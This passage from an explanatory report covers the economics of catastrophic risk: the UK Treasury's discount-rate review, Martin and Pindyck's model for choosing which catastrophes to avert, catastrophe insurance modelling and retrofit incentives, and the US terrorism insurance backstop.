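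A benefit of £100m in year 30 is worth £41.2m at 3% and £64.0m at 1.5%. The gap widens with time. Under the review's schedule, the standard rate falls to 2.5% from year 31 and the social insurance rate to 1%, so £100m in year 75 is worth about £13.6m in a standard project and £40.9m in a social insurance project.

The lower rate only partly corrects the error of a fixed L. It gives more weight to benefits that the analyst has already estimated, but it does not depend on how much the project reduces the risk. A pandemic programme that halves the hazard and one that cuts it by 1% would both be discounted at 1.5%. The department has to include the difference in its forecast of benefits, and if it overlooks the avoided pandemics there, it will still undervalue the better programme. The rate also does not determine how much society should pay to avert one disaster when several threaten it, a problem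 that Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck address with a model of seven catastrophes.

For the largest and most complex projects, Freeman and Groom recommend that departments model the effect on people's welfare directly instead of relying on a standard discount rate, partly because such a project may alter the growth of the whole economy. The same reasoning applies to a project big enough to alter the national hazard. They also recommend direct modelling for effects beyond 125 years, where small errors in the discount rate become very large errors in present value.

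The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the UK's main actuarial body, welcomed the greater attention to downside risk. In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (August 2026), its working group singled out social insurance as deserving more attention. The group had wanted the Treasury to supplement discounting with scenario analysis and stress tests, but warned that practical, consistent methods were still hard to develop.

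The actuaries' examples of social insurance are broader than the review's and include flood defences and more resilient infrastructure, which are most valuable when something goes wrong. Freeman and Groom's reason for the lower rate applies only to benefits that arrive when the nation as a whole is much poorer. A flood that ruins one town barely changes average consumption in Britain, so an ordinary flood wall would probably not qualify. The review would deal with poorer places separately, by giving more weight to benefits for people on low incomes.

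### The Treasury's response

The Treasury published its response to the Green Book discount rate review on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed in the Budget that the standard rate would fall from 3.5% to 3%. The rate had been 3.5% since 2003, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*.

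The University of York (2026) reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They also agreed to review the rate every five years. The 1.5% rate for social insurance was a separate recommendation from the 3% standard rate, so the cut in the standard rate does not by itself mean that a pandemic programme can use 1.5%. At 3%, £155m of benefits in year 30 counts for as much as £100m would at 1.5%.

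## Martin and Pindyck's model of seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that projects big enough to change how much a whole society consumes cannot safely be appraised one at a time, because paying for one changes what the others are worth. An analyst can safely ignore this effect for a small project such as a village bypass. But when several catastrophes threaten, society may do best not to avert some of them, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

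### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Their simplest example has two dates, today and a later date, with no discounting. Society consumes 1 unit today. Two catastrophes are certain to strike at the later date unless society averts them, and each halves consumption. Later consumption is 1 if society averts both, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither.

Utility depends on η, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer (the Treasury calls it μ). When η is 2, the utility of consuming C is −1/C. A fall in consumption from 1 to 0.5 then lowers utility by one unit, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by two.

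If society averts neither catastrophe, its welfare over the two dates is −(1 + 4) = −5. If it gives up a fraction w of its consumption at both dates to avert one of them, its welfare is −(1 + 2)/(1 − w). This equals −5 when w is 0.4, so society would give up to 40% of its consumption. If only one catastrophe had threatened, welfare would have started at −3, and society would have given up to 33% to avert it. Society would give up to 60% to avert both, because −2/(1 − 0.6) = −5. This is less than the 80% found by adding the two separate figures of 40%.

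The rise from 33% to 40% comes from the catastrophe that society leaves in place. It makes the future poorer, which has two opposing consequences. The other catastrophe has less consumption left to destroy, but people value each lost unit more. The balance depends on η:

| η | Willingness to pay if only one catastrophe threatens | Willingness to pay to avert one if a second also threatens |
|---|---|---|
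| 0.5 | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 39% | 48% |

Background risk therefore raises willingness to pay only if η is above 1. Martin and Pindyck note that studies in finance and macroeconomics put η between 2 and 5. The Treasury's February 2026 guidance used 1, at which background risk has no effect on willingness to pay. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25, and used similar reasoning for their lower discount rate on social insurance projects.

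Most of the gap between 60% and 80% arises because paying to avert the first catastrophe leaves society with less to spend on the second. After paying 40% of its consumption to avert the first, society has 60% left. Paying 40% of that would add 24 points, for a total of 64%, which accounts for 16 of the missing 20 points. The other 4 arise because the first catastrophe no longer threatens, so society will pay only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the second.

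Suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because society would pay up to 40% to avert one catastrophe. Welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −3/0.65 = −4.62 if it averts one, and −2/0.65² = −4.73 if it averts both. Society should therefore avert exactly one, and it doesn't matter which because the two are identical.

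This calculation favors the second project because it sets that project's cost at 35% of what remains after the first, or about 23% of original consumption. If each project instead cost 35% of original consumption, averting both catastrophes would leave society with 0.3 units at each date and welfare of −6.67, which is worse than doing nothing.

### The selection rule

The full model replaces the two dates with an endless future in which consumption grows steadily. Each type of catastrophe has its own constant hazard rate and can strike repeatedly. Every strike permanently cuts consumption by a random percentage. Society can avert a type for good by paying a permanent tax τ on consumption. Its willingness to pay, w, is the highest tax rate it would accept to do so.

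Martin and Pindyck convert both percentages into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

B is the benefit of averting a catastrophe and K is the cost. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

The benefits add up while the costs multiply, so each extra project has to clear a higher bar. If society is going to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if

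B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, η is 3, and society would pay 60% to avert the first catastrophe and 20% to avert the second. Averting the second costs only 10%, but society should not avert it, because B₂/K₂ is 2.4, below the hurdle of 6.25. Once the first has been averted, willingness to pay to avert the second falls from 20% to about 4%.

The hurdle does not depend on K₁, the cost of the first project. Costs and losses are both percentages of consumption, so the tax that funds the first project reduces them by the same proportion and cancels out. The hurdle rises only because the first catastrophe no longer makes the future poorer. If costs were fixed amounts instead, the cost of the first project would also affect the hurdle.

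Picking the best project first and working down the list can also give the wrong answer. Suppose η is 2, one catastrophe costs 33% to avert and is worth 50%, and two smaller ones each cost 20% and are worth 37.5%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the large one, which scores 1.33 on the formula above. But averting just the two smaller ones scores highest, at 1.41, compared with 1.37 for averting all three. In general an analyst has to check every combination, and with seven catastrophes there are 128.

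Most real policies reduce a hazard without eliminating it. The model allows for this by splitting one catastrophe into several. If one measure removes 20% of a hazard, a more expensive one removes another 30%, and nothing affects the remaining half, the analyst enters three catastrophes and marks the last, the inelastic part of the risk, as impossible to avert. Each part has its share of the original B, which makes partial reduction worth more than a proportional share of the value of full removal. If η is 2 and society would pay 40% to remove a hazard, it would pay 25% to halve it.

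Allowing partial reduction can change which catastrophe takes priority. In one example with two catastrophes, if society must avert each one completely or not at all, it should avert only the second. If it can avert any fraction of either at a proportionate cost, it should avert the first completely and reduce the second by 37%.

### The seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven threats, assuming that consumption grows by 2% a year and that society discounts future utility at 2%.

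| Catastrophe | Events per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay and best choice, η = 2 | Willingness to pay and best choice, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, leave | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, leave |
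| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, leave |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, leave | 2.0%, leave |

Willingness to pay exceeds the cost in every row, so appraising each catastrophe separately would lead to averting all seven. That would cost about 16% of consumption and be worth 34% at η = 2 or 44% at η = 4. It would be better than doing nothing, but worse than averting only the best five or the best four.

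Climate and bioterrorism swap places as η rises. A climate catastrophe is rare and severe, whereas a bioterrorist attack is ten times as likely and much milder. A higher η gives more weight to the worst losses, so it favours acting on climate. At η = 4, storms have a benefit-cost ratio of 4.7, just below the hurdle of 4.8.

Martin and Pindyck call these numbers rough, and some are little more than guesses. They knew of no estimate of the cost of preventing a mega-virus. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years ranged from about 5% to 50%, and they used a figure in between. The nuclear estimates concern attacks on American cities, while the flood, storm and earthquake rates are averages for 196 countries, so the table doesn't describe any single society.

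Martin and Pindyck set the cost of averting a climate catastrophe at 4% by doubling the midpoint of a range of 1% to 3% of GDP for complying with the Kyoto Protocol. Doubling the whole range gives 2% to 6%. At a cost of 3%, society should avert the climate catastrophe at η = 2 as well, so the table is not a good reason to neglect climate change.

The method is more useful than the numbers. An analyst who uses it can't decide in advance which risks to treat as background, because the calculation determines which ones society should leave in place. Some of the risks left in place will be elastic. In the table, for example, society could prevent earthquake damage for 1% of consumption but is better off living with the risk.

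### When nobody can avert one of the threats

An inelastic risk does not drop out of this model. If η is above 1, it raises every B in the same proportion and leaves every K unchanged, which makes more projects worthwhile. Suppose that no policy could prevent the mega-virus. Applying the rule to the figures for η = 4 gives:

| Treatment of the mega-virus | Catastrophes to avert |
|---|---|
| Society can avert it for 2% of consumption | Mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods |
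| Nobody can avert it | Climate, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms |
| The analyst leaves it out | Climate, nuclear terrorism, floods |

Society should pay to avert storms only if it cannot avert the virus. An analyst who left the virus out because it was unavoidable would put willingness to pay to avert storms at 3.0% instead of 8.2%, and would wrongly reject doing so. It is correct to hold the risk of the virus fixed here, but a mistake to set it to zero, even though it is the same under every option.

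The effect reverses if the background catastrophe kills everyone. A fixed extinction hazard acts like a higher discount rate and lowers every B. With an extinction hazard of 1% a year and η = 2, willingness to pay to avert the mega-virus falls from 15.9% to 12.1%. For climate it falls from 4.8% to 3.5%, which is less than the cost of averting it. Thorstad's objection to the biosecurity estimate relied on the same effect.

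### Catastrophes that kill

A mega-virus would do most of its damage by killing people. The 2015 model treats the death of 1% of the population as equivalent to a 5% fall in everyone's consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, modeled deaths directly.

Martin and Pindyck start from the value of a statistical life, which most studies put at between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption. They use 7 and calculate that, at η = 2, a person's death reduces welfare as much as an 88% fall in that person's consumption. On the same basis, a pandemic that kills 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu, is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

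The two threats in the new model are pandemics, which kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged, and economic collapses, which cut consumption but kill nobody. In the milder of two scenarios, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. A collapse occurs about every 13 years and cuts consumption by an average of 12%. With η at 3, society would pay about 10% of its consumption forever to end pandemics and 23% to end collapses. By their formulas, ending both is worth about 29%. In the more severe scenario, society would pay 18% to end pandemics and 31% to end collapses.

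The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds, because deaths divide the population into two groups with different levels of consumption. The analyst has to calculate welfare under each policy and compare the results. Projects still compete, perhaps more strongly, because people can be willing to pay more to avert catastrophes that kill. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an early draft (Pindyck and Martin, 2017), gave the example that averting a major pandemic might crowd out a policy to avert extreme climate change.

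The value of a statistical life is estimated from small changes in small risks, and it becomes implausible when applied to everyone. The lives of the whole US population would be worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck therefore tried multiples of 2 and 3 instead of 7. Willingness to pay to end pandemics was still 4% to 9% of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year in the United States. The 2018 budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion. Their conclusion that the country spends too little on pandemics does not depend on the exact multiple.

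Their finding about background risk is less secure. They estimate that willingness to pay to end pandemics would be about a third lower if economic collapses stopped. This follows from their assumption that the value of a statistical life stays at seven times lifetime consumption however poor people become. When η is above 1, this assumption implies that a death reduces utility more in a poor society than in a rich one.

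The standard model, as set out by Hammitt and Treich (2007) in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, implies the opposite. It assumes that an extra pound is worth more to someone who survives than to someone who dies. A poorer person then loses less utility by dying and also finds it harder to spare money for safety, so the threat of collapse would lower willingness to pay to end pandemics. Some estimates that Martin and Pindyck cite support their view, with the value of a statistical life rising by only 0.5% to 0.6% when income rises by 1%. But they also cite work showing that such a slow rise is inconsistent with η above 1. The direction of the effect is therefore unsettled when the catastrophe takes lives.

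### Background risk for one person

The theory is clearer for risks to money. In 1996 Christian Gollier and John Pratt introduced the idea of *risk vulnerability*, which means that an unavoidable fair gamble, one with no gain or loss on average, makes a person more averse to a second, unrelated gamble. According to Martin and Pindyck, this happens when people become less averse to a gamble of a given size as they get richer, and that decline slows as wealth grows. Utility functions with a constant η meet both conditions.

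Someone with £100,000 and η = 2 would pay £1,000 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose £10,000. If they also faced an unavoidable toss for £50,000, they would pay about £1,870 to avoid the first, because the second might leave them with only £50,000, and losing another £10,000 would then hurt far more. The background catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's model always make society poorer, unlike Gollier and Pratt's gambles.

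Risks to life work differently, because money is worth less to the dead. Let p be a person's total risk of death. Let u be their utility if they live and v their utility if they die, which may include the satisfaction of leaving a bequest. Write u′ and v′ for the value of an extra pound in each case. Hammitt and Treich's standard formula is then

value of a statistical life = (u − v) / ((1 − p)u′ + pv′).

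The numerator is what the person stands to lose, and the denominator is the expected value of the money they give up. Since v′ is smaller than u′, a higher p lowers the denominator and raises the amount they will pay. This is the dead-anyway effect from Pratt and Zeckhauser's game of Russian roulette.

The formula gives the value of cutting the *total* risk of death. For a policy that cuts only one cause, the analyst has to multiply it by 1 − b, where b is the probability of death from other, independent causes. Suppose an extra pound is worth half as much as a bequest as it is to a living person, and the cause that the policy targets is itself rare. Willingness to pay for a small reduction changes as follows:

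| Background risk of death | Paying to cut the total risk | Paying to cut one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.5% | −0.5% |
| 10% | +5% | −5% |
| 50% | +33% | −33% |

The last column shows the pattern that Eeckhoudt and Hammitt found. The bequest causes the reduction. If money were worth nothing after death, the two effects would cancel, and the background risk would not change what someone pays to cut one cause. They found that background *financial* risk also lowers the value of a statistical life, but makes people more willing to pay for protection against other financial risks.

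Financial markets can weaken the dead-anyway effect. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes people cannot buy annuities or life insurance. An annuity pays only while its owner is alive, so someone without heirs can use one to avoid leaving behind money that would be wasted.

Hammitt and Treich note that Pratt and Zeckhauser proposed adjusting estimates of the value of a statistical life to keep the dead-anyway effect out of public decisions. The adjustment would be small for most policies. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt concluded that the common practice of ignoring background risk when valuing a statistical life is unlikely to cause much bias in most applications.

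## Earthquake and hurricane insurance

Insurers can't prevent earthquakes or hurricanes, so they take the rate of these events as given and estimate what they will cost. Insurers and their customers can still reduce the damage, for instance by strengthening buildings, which Ehrlich and Becker call self-insurance.

### Inside a catastrophe model

Before Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, insurers estimated future losses from past claims. Modellers projected that Andrew could cost insurers as much as $13 billion, and companies that relied on their claims records did not believe it. The final bill was $15.5 billion, and several insurers became insolvent. NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, recounts this history and divides a catastrophe model into four modules:

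1. The hazard module is a catalogue of simulated events, each with a strength, a location, a path and an annual rate. For each event it gives the wind speed or shaking at every place affected. Earthquake modellers draw on the US Geological Survey's estimates of where and when faults may slip and how hard the ground will then shake.
2. The exposure module lists the insurer's buildings, with their addresses, construction, insured values and policy terms.
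3. The vulnerability module converts the wind speed or shaking at each building into expected damage. A stronger connection between roof and wall lowers the damage at a given wind speed.
4. The financial module applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance to turn the damage into the insurer's loss.

Only the hazard module contains event rates. An insurer can change the results of the other three modules by dropping customers, raising deductibles or rewarding customers for stronger roofs. Stronger roofs reduce the damage, while dropping customers and raising deductibles only change who pays for it.

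### From simulated years to an average annual loss

The model simulates many years of events and adds up the insurer's losses in each. Suppose it produces 1,000 years with the following results:

| Number of years | Loss in each | Contribution to average annual loss | Chance per year of losing at least this much | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | None | $0 | – | – |
| 60 | $20m | $1.2m | 10% | 10 years |
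| 30 | $50m | $1.5m | 4% | 25 years |
| 10 | $200m | $2.0m | 1% | 100 years |

The average annual loss is the total loss divided by the number of years, which here gives $4.7m. The modelling company Verisk put the average annual loss for insured property worldwide at $152 billion, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers facing growing losses from Natural Catastrophes* (2025).

An exceedance curve shows the annual chance of a loss at or above each size. The return period is 1 divided by that chance, which gives the average time between such losses, not a fixed interval. A 1-in-100-year loss has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in 50 years.

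### Why the premium is several times the expected loss

A premium has to cover the average annual loss, the cost of keeping enough capital to pay for a rare large loss, and expenses such as commissions, taxes and overheads. If K is the capital, c is the extra annual return that investors want for putting it at risk, and s is the share of premiums that goes on expenses, then

premium = (average annual loss + cK) / (1 − s).

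US regulators base their capital charge for hurricanes and earthquakes on the 1-in-100-year loss, which is $200m in the table. If the insurer holds that much capital, with c at 6% and s at 20%, premiums must total ($4.7m + $12m)/0.8, or about $20.9m. Customers then pay more than four times their expected losses, mainly for capital that the insurer needs in full only one year in 100.

The capital costs so much because the losses happen at the same time. If 10,000 homes each have a 1% chance per year of suffering $20,000 of damage, the average annual loss is $2m. When the damage comes from house fires that start independently, about 100 owners claim in a typical year and about 124 in a 1-in-100 bad year, when the insurer pays $2.5m. When it comes from an earthquake that damages every home at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200m in the other. At 6%, the capital needed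 beyond the average loss costs about $30,000 a year for the fires and $11.9m for the earthquake. This difference would be the same even if seismologists knew the 1% rate exactly.

Reinsurers, which insure insurers, lower this cost by covering places that rarely have disasters in the same year. Suppose a reinsurer covers ten regions, each with an independent 1% chance of a $200m loss in a given year. The chance that two or more have losses in the same year is about 0.4%, so $200m of capital would cover every claim in more than 99 years out of 100. Ten insurers covering one region each would need $2 billion in total. Sharing capital cuts its annual cost from $12m per region to $1.2m. The saving is smaller in practice because one hurricane can hit several states.

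Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors might put up $200 million and receive interest on it, but if a specified hurricane or earthquake happens, some or all of their money goes to the insurer. Investors held $65.6 billion of these bonds at the end of June 2026, according to the trade publication Artemis (2026).

The price of this protection depends on how much capital is available as well as on the hazard. The spread, which is the interest investors receive above a safe rate, widened after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers. But the average spread on bonds issued in the first half of 2026 was 0.96 percentage points lower than a year earlier, even though their expected loss was 0.30 points higher, according to Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods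 Market* (2026). On a $200m bond, 0.96 points is $1.9m a year, nearly as much as the average annual loss from the 1-in-100-year event. Premiums can therefore fall while the hazard rises. Private insurers refuse to fully cover some losses, such as those from nuclear accidents, at any price.

### A retrofit that halves the loss

Suppose a town can spend $10m on strengthening its buildings, which would halve the damage from the 1-in-100-year event from $200m to $100m. The average annual loss from that event falls from $2m to $1m. Saving $1m a year for 50 years is worth

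$1m × (1 − 1.03^(−50)) / 0.03 = $25.7m

today at a discount rate of 3%, or about 2.6 times the cost. The event rate is 1% a year with or without the retrofit.

The fixed rate still affects the result because it multiplies the reduction in damage. In the speed limit and ozone examples, the fixed risks cancelled because they were added to the part that policy could change. Here, a 10% error in the rate causes a 10% error in the benefit. If the event happened once in 300 years instead of once in 100, the same retrofit would save only $8.6m and would not be worth its cost.

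The average annual loss also leaves out the saving on capital. If all ten regions in the reinsurance example retrofitted their buildings, the reinsurer would need half as much capital, which would save each region another $0.6m a year.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) applies a similar test to its grants for reducing disaster damage. The Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster aid, requires projects to be cost-effective. RAND explains that the present value of their benefits must at least equal their costs. Applicants have complained that the analysis is cumbersome. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Pre-Disaster Mitigation (PDM) Congressionally Directed Spending (CDS) Grant Program* (2026), which opened in June 2026, offers about $190m for an expected 125 projects.

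The discount rate has recently had a large effect on which projects pass. In April 2025 the White House budget office restored guidance from 1992, which raised FEMA's rate from 3.1% to 7%. Projects that had not received an award by then had to use the higher rate, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* (2025). In Tidal Basin and Michael Baker's *BRIC 2026 Webinar* (2026), consultants were still telling applicants to use it. Against a 1-in-100-year event, the higher rate cuts the benefit of the $10m retrofit from $25.2m to $13.8m, and the retrofit still passes. Against a 1-in-200-year event, the benefit falls from $12.6m to $6.9m, so a retrofit that would have passed now fails.

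### Premium discounts in Alabama

A homeowner who strengthens a roof bears the whole cost, but much of the saving goes to the insurer. A premium discount passes some of that saving back. Alabama requires discounts for homes that meet FORTIFIED, a voluntary standard from the insurance industry's Institute for Business & Home Safety. The basic level includes a sealed roof deck, locked-down roof edges and impact-resistant shingles. The Gold level also ties the whole structure together. The state set the discounts at 35% to 60% of the hurricane part of the premium and 20% to 35% of the part for other wind damage, according to the Alabama Department of Insurance's *Alabama Announces New Mitigation Discounts for IBHS FORTIFIED Structures* (2016). The state also gives $10,000 grants for retrofits. *Resilience in Alabama* (Powell, 2025) reports that it had spent $100m on more than 10,000 of these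 grants by November 2025.

Hurricane Sally tested the standard when it came ashore in September 2020 as a strong category 2 storm. The University of Alabama collected insurers' records for about 40,000 coastal homes, of which 7,417 were FORTIFIED. The Alabama Department of Insurance's *Fortified homes performed better during Hurricane Sally than traditional construction, study shows* (2025) reports that FORTIFIED homes made 55% to 74% fewer claims, depending on which level of the standard they met, and that their average claim was 15% to 40% smaller. Insurers' losses as a share of premiums were also 51% to 72% lower for these homes. That difference probably understates the reduction in damage, because discounts had already lowered the premiums on FORTIFIED homes.

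Retrofits lowered the chance of a claim, although they did not change the chance of a hurricane. They are therefore self-insurance (reducing the size of a loss) against the storm, but self-protection (reducing the probability of a loss) against a claim.

The study estimated that insurers would have saved $105.6m if every home in Sally's path had met the basic standard, and $116.1m if every home had met the Gold standard. The roof accounted for most of the savings, at least in a category 2 storm, though Gold should help more in stronger storms.

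These results suggest that discounts of 35% to 60% are not too generous. However, the results come from one storm, the study left out damage from falling trees, and owners who choose FORTIFIED may also look after their homes better. The standard requires an independent evaluation, which may explain why FORTIFIED homes did better than homes built to local codes with identical criteria. Other states are following Alabama. Minnesota set minimum discounts for the wind and hail part of premiums in the Minnesota Department of Commerce's *Administrative Bulletin 2026-1* (2026).

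### When the hazard drifts

The retrofit example held the event rate at 1% for 50 years. That is reasonable for earthquakes but less so for hurricanes. The long-run rate of earthquakes hardly changes within the life of a building, even though scientists revise their estimates of it.

Sobel and Emanuel (2025), in *Hurricane risk in a changing climate*, judge that the present US hurricane hazard is above its long-term average, and note that insurers' models are still calibrated to historical data. They are confident that warming brings heavier rain and more coastal flooding, and fairly confident that it brings stronger winds. They don't know whether it brings more storms.

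Atlantic storms have become more frequent since the 1980s, and Sobel and Emanuel attribute much of the increase to cleaner air. Soot and sulphates from American and European industry used to reflect sunlight and cool the ocean, until clean-air laws removed most of them. The hurricane rate that insurers treat as fixed therefore seems to have risen partly as an unintended result of government policy. Little of this pollution remains, so the same increase is unlikely to happen again.

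*Recalibrating Risk* (Liu, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far models based on past storms understate losses. Some of the researchers work for Schroders Capital's catastrophe investment business. The team used the relationship between past warming and ocean and atmospheric conditions to simulate how many storms of each category would reach land in a warmer climate. They then took a table of simulated storms based on the historical climate and copied or deleted storms until it matched the new rates. With warming of 1.2°C, close to today's level, the average annual loss was 15% higher than in the original table. At 2°C, which they expect around 2057, it was 44% higher.

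Other estimates for 2°C are mostly lower. When Liu and colleagues put storm rates from two other sources through the same procedure, the average annual loss rose by 10% and 17%. The estimates differ mainly in the number of storms. In Liu and colleagues' own model, changing only storm intensity raised losses by 3%, while changing only storm frequency raised them by 40%. The largest estimate therefore depends most on storm frequency, which climate scientists understand least.

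Copying storms also cannot produce one worse than the worst already in the table. The 1-in-100-year loss rose by only 5% at 1.2°C of warming, an increase Liu and colleagues think is too low. This limitation is serious because regulators use the 1-in-100-year loss to decide how much capital insurers should hold.

Using their figures for average annual loss, the retrofit would save $1.15m in the first year instead of $1m, and the saving would then grow by about 0.6% a year. Over 50 years at a 3% discount rate, the retrofit would be worth about $33m, so an analyst who held the hazard at its historical level would understate the benefit by more than a fifth. FEMA's change of discount rate cuts the benefit by 45%, so correcting the hazard estimate is worthwhile but matters less for this retrofit than the choice of discount rate.

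An insurer is less exposed than a building's owner to a hazard that changes over time. Most home policies last a year, so an insurer with an up-to-date model can reasonably hold the hazard fixed for that year and raise the price in the next. The building may stand until 2080, but this year's premium includes no charge for the storms of 2060, so it gives a developer too little reason to prepare for them. The problem may be worst in places that have had few hurricanes. A study from the insurer MS Amlin found the steepest relative increases in insured losses in New York and Boston, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From US Hurricanes Could Rise by 50% With Global Warming* (2025).

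### What insurers and regulators have changed

Liu and colleagues note that insurers now commonly adjust the event rates in the models they buy. Regulators have moved more slowly. According to NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property* (2025), they have collected climate-adjusted estimates of catastrophe losses from insurers since the end of 2024, but for information only. These estimates do not yet affect how much capital an insurer must hold.

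California has gone further, though for wildfires. It used to make insurers base the overall level of their fire rates on past losses, which lag behind a rising hazard. Its new rules let insurers use wildfire models that the state has reviewed, but those that do must also provide cover in fire-prone areas (California Department of Insurance, 2025). *Department of Insurance Allows Insurers to Base Rates on Wildfire Models* (Torres, 2025) reports that the state reviewed three models in summer 2025.

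By May 2026, nine insurance groups had asked for rate increases of 6.9% or less and promised to stay and grow in California, according to the California Department of Insurance (2026). The department also says that the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 did not lead to the price spikes and mass cancellations that followed earlier disasters, and that growth in the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, appears to be slowing. However, the department is judging its own policy after only a short time, and the modest increases may be due as much to cheap reinsurance as to better models. AM Best, a credit rating agency, estimated that the supply of reinsurance capital exceeded demand by more than 25% in 2026, according to *Catastrophe Bond Issuance Hits Record $17.3 Billion in First Half* (2026).

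## Government backstops for terrorism, nuclear and AI losses

Insurers can estimate how often hurricanes will strike, but terrorist attacks are much harder to predict because they are rare and attackers choose their targets. An insurance lobbyist quoted in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) adds that terrorists adapt to defences and that data on attempted attacks is secret.

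Suppose an attack would cost an insurer $10 billion and the annual probability of an attack could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, so the expected loss is between $10 million and $200 million a year. Few customers will buy cover priced for the higher figure, but premiums based on the lower one may cover only a twentieth of the expected loss. Either way, the insurer needs capital to pay the $10 billion, the same expense that made earthquake premiums several times the expected loss.

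Before September 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism, often because they didn't mention it. The attacks that month cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, of which reinsurers paid two-thirds, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers then asked to exclude terrorism, and most state regulators had agreed by early 2002. *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026) describes the danger that lending and construction would stop. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of a policy and commits the government to sharing the largest losses. Insurers may set their own price for the cover, and customers may decline it.

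### How the terrorism programme divides a loss

The Federal Insurance Office, which is part of the US Treasury, sets out the rules:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies that an attack was terrorism. It must have caused at least $5m of losses.
2. The government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks reach $200m in the year.
3. Each insurer pays its own losses up to a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance that the Act covers.
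4. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%.
5. Payments stop when total insured losses for the year reach $100 billion. Policyholders bear the rest.
6. The Treasury recovers its money through a surcharge on all policies of the eligible types, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. If the industry's own payments are below a threshold, which is $58.7 billion for 2026, the Treasury must collect 140% of the amount due for recovery. Above the threshold, recovery is at the Secretary's discretion.

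An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums could lose $5 billion in one attack. With the programme, it would pay a $200 million deductible plus 20% of the remaining $4.8 billion, for a total of $1.16 billion. It still doesn't know how likely the attack is, but misjudging the probability is less dangerous because its worst-case loss is smaller.

In 2026 the Treasury asked insurers what they would pay after a hypothetical attack, both physical and digital, on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Small insurers did not have to answer. The others put their losses at $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it from cyber claims. Their answers add up as follows:

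| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | $5.0 billion |
| Private reinsurers, within the deductibles | $3.5 billion |
| The government, above the deductibles | $4.8 billion |
| Insurers, above the deductibles | $0.6 billion |
| Private reinsurers, above the deductibles | $0.6 billion |

The Treasury would then have to collect about $6.8 billion in surcharges, roughly 2% of one year's eligible premiums, so in effect it would be lending the money. Its advantage over a private insurer is that it can borrow after an attack instead of holding capital for decades beforehand. The programme takes the chance of an attack as given and finances the loss.

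No attack has ever triggered the government's terrorism backstop. From 2003 to 2025, insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums, not counting companies that insure only their owners. A repeat of the September 2001 attacks would have cost nearly that much, and an attack twice as expensive would exceed the backstop's $100 billion cap.

The programme expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to 2034 and raise the certification threshold to $10m starting in 2029, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September. Hemenway reports that the bills differ, so Congress still has to agree on one text. Insurers want a deal by the end of 2026 because they are already negotiating policies that run past the expiry date.

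### Price-Anderson

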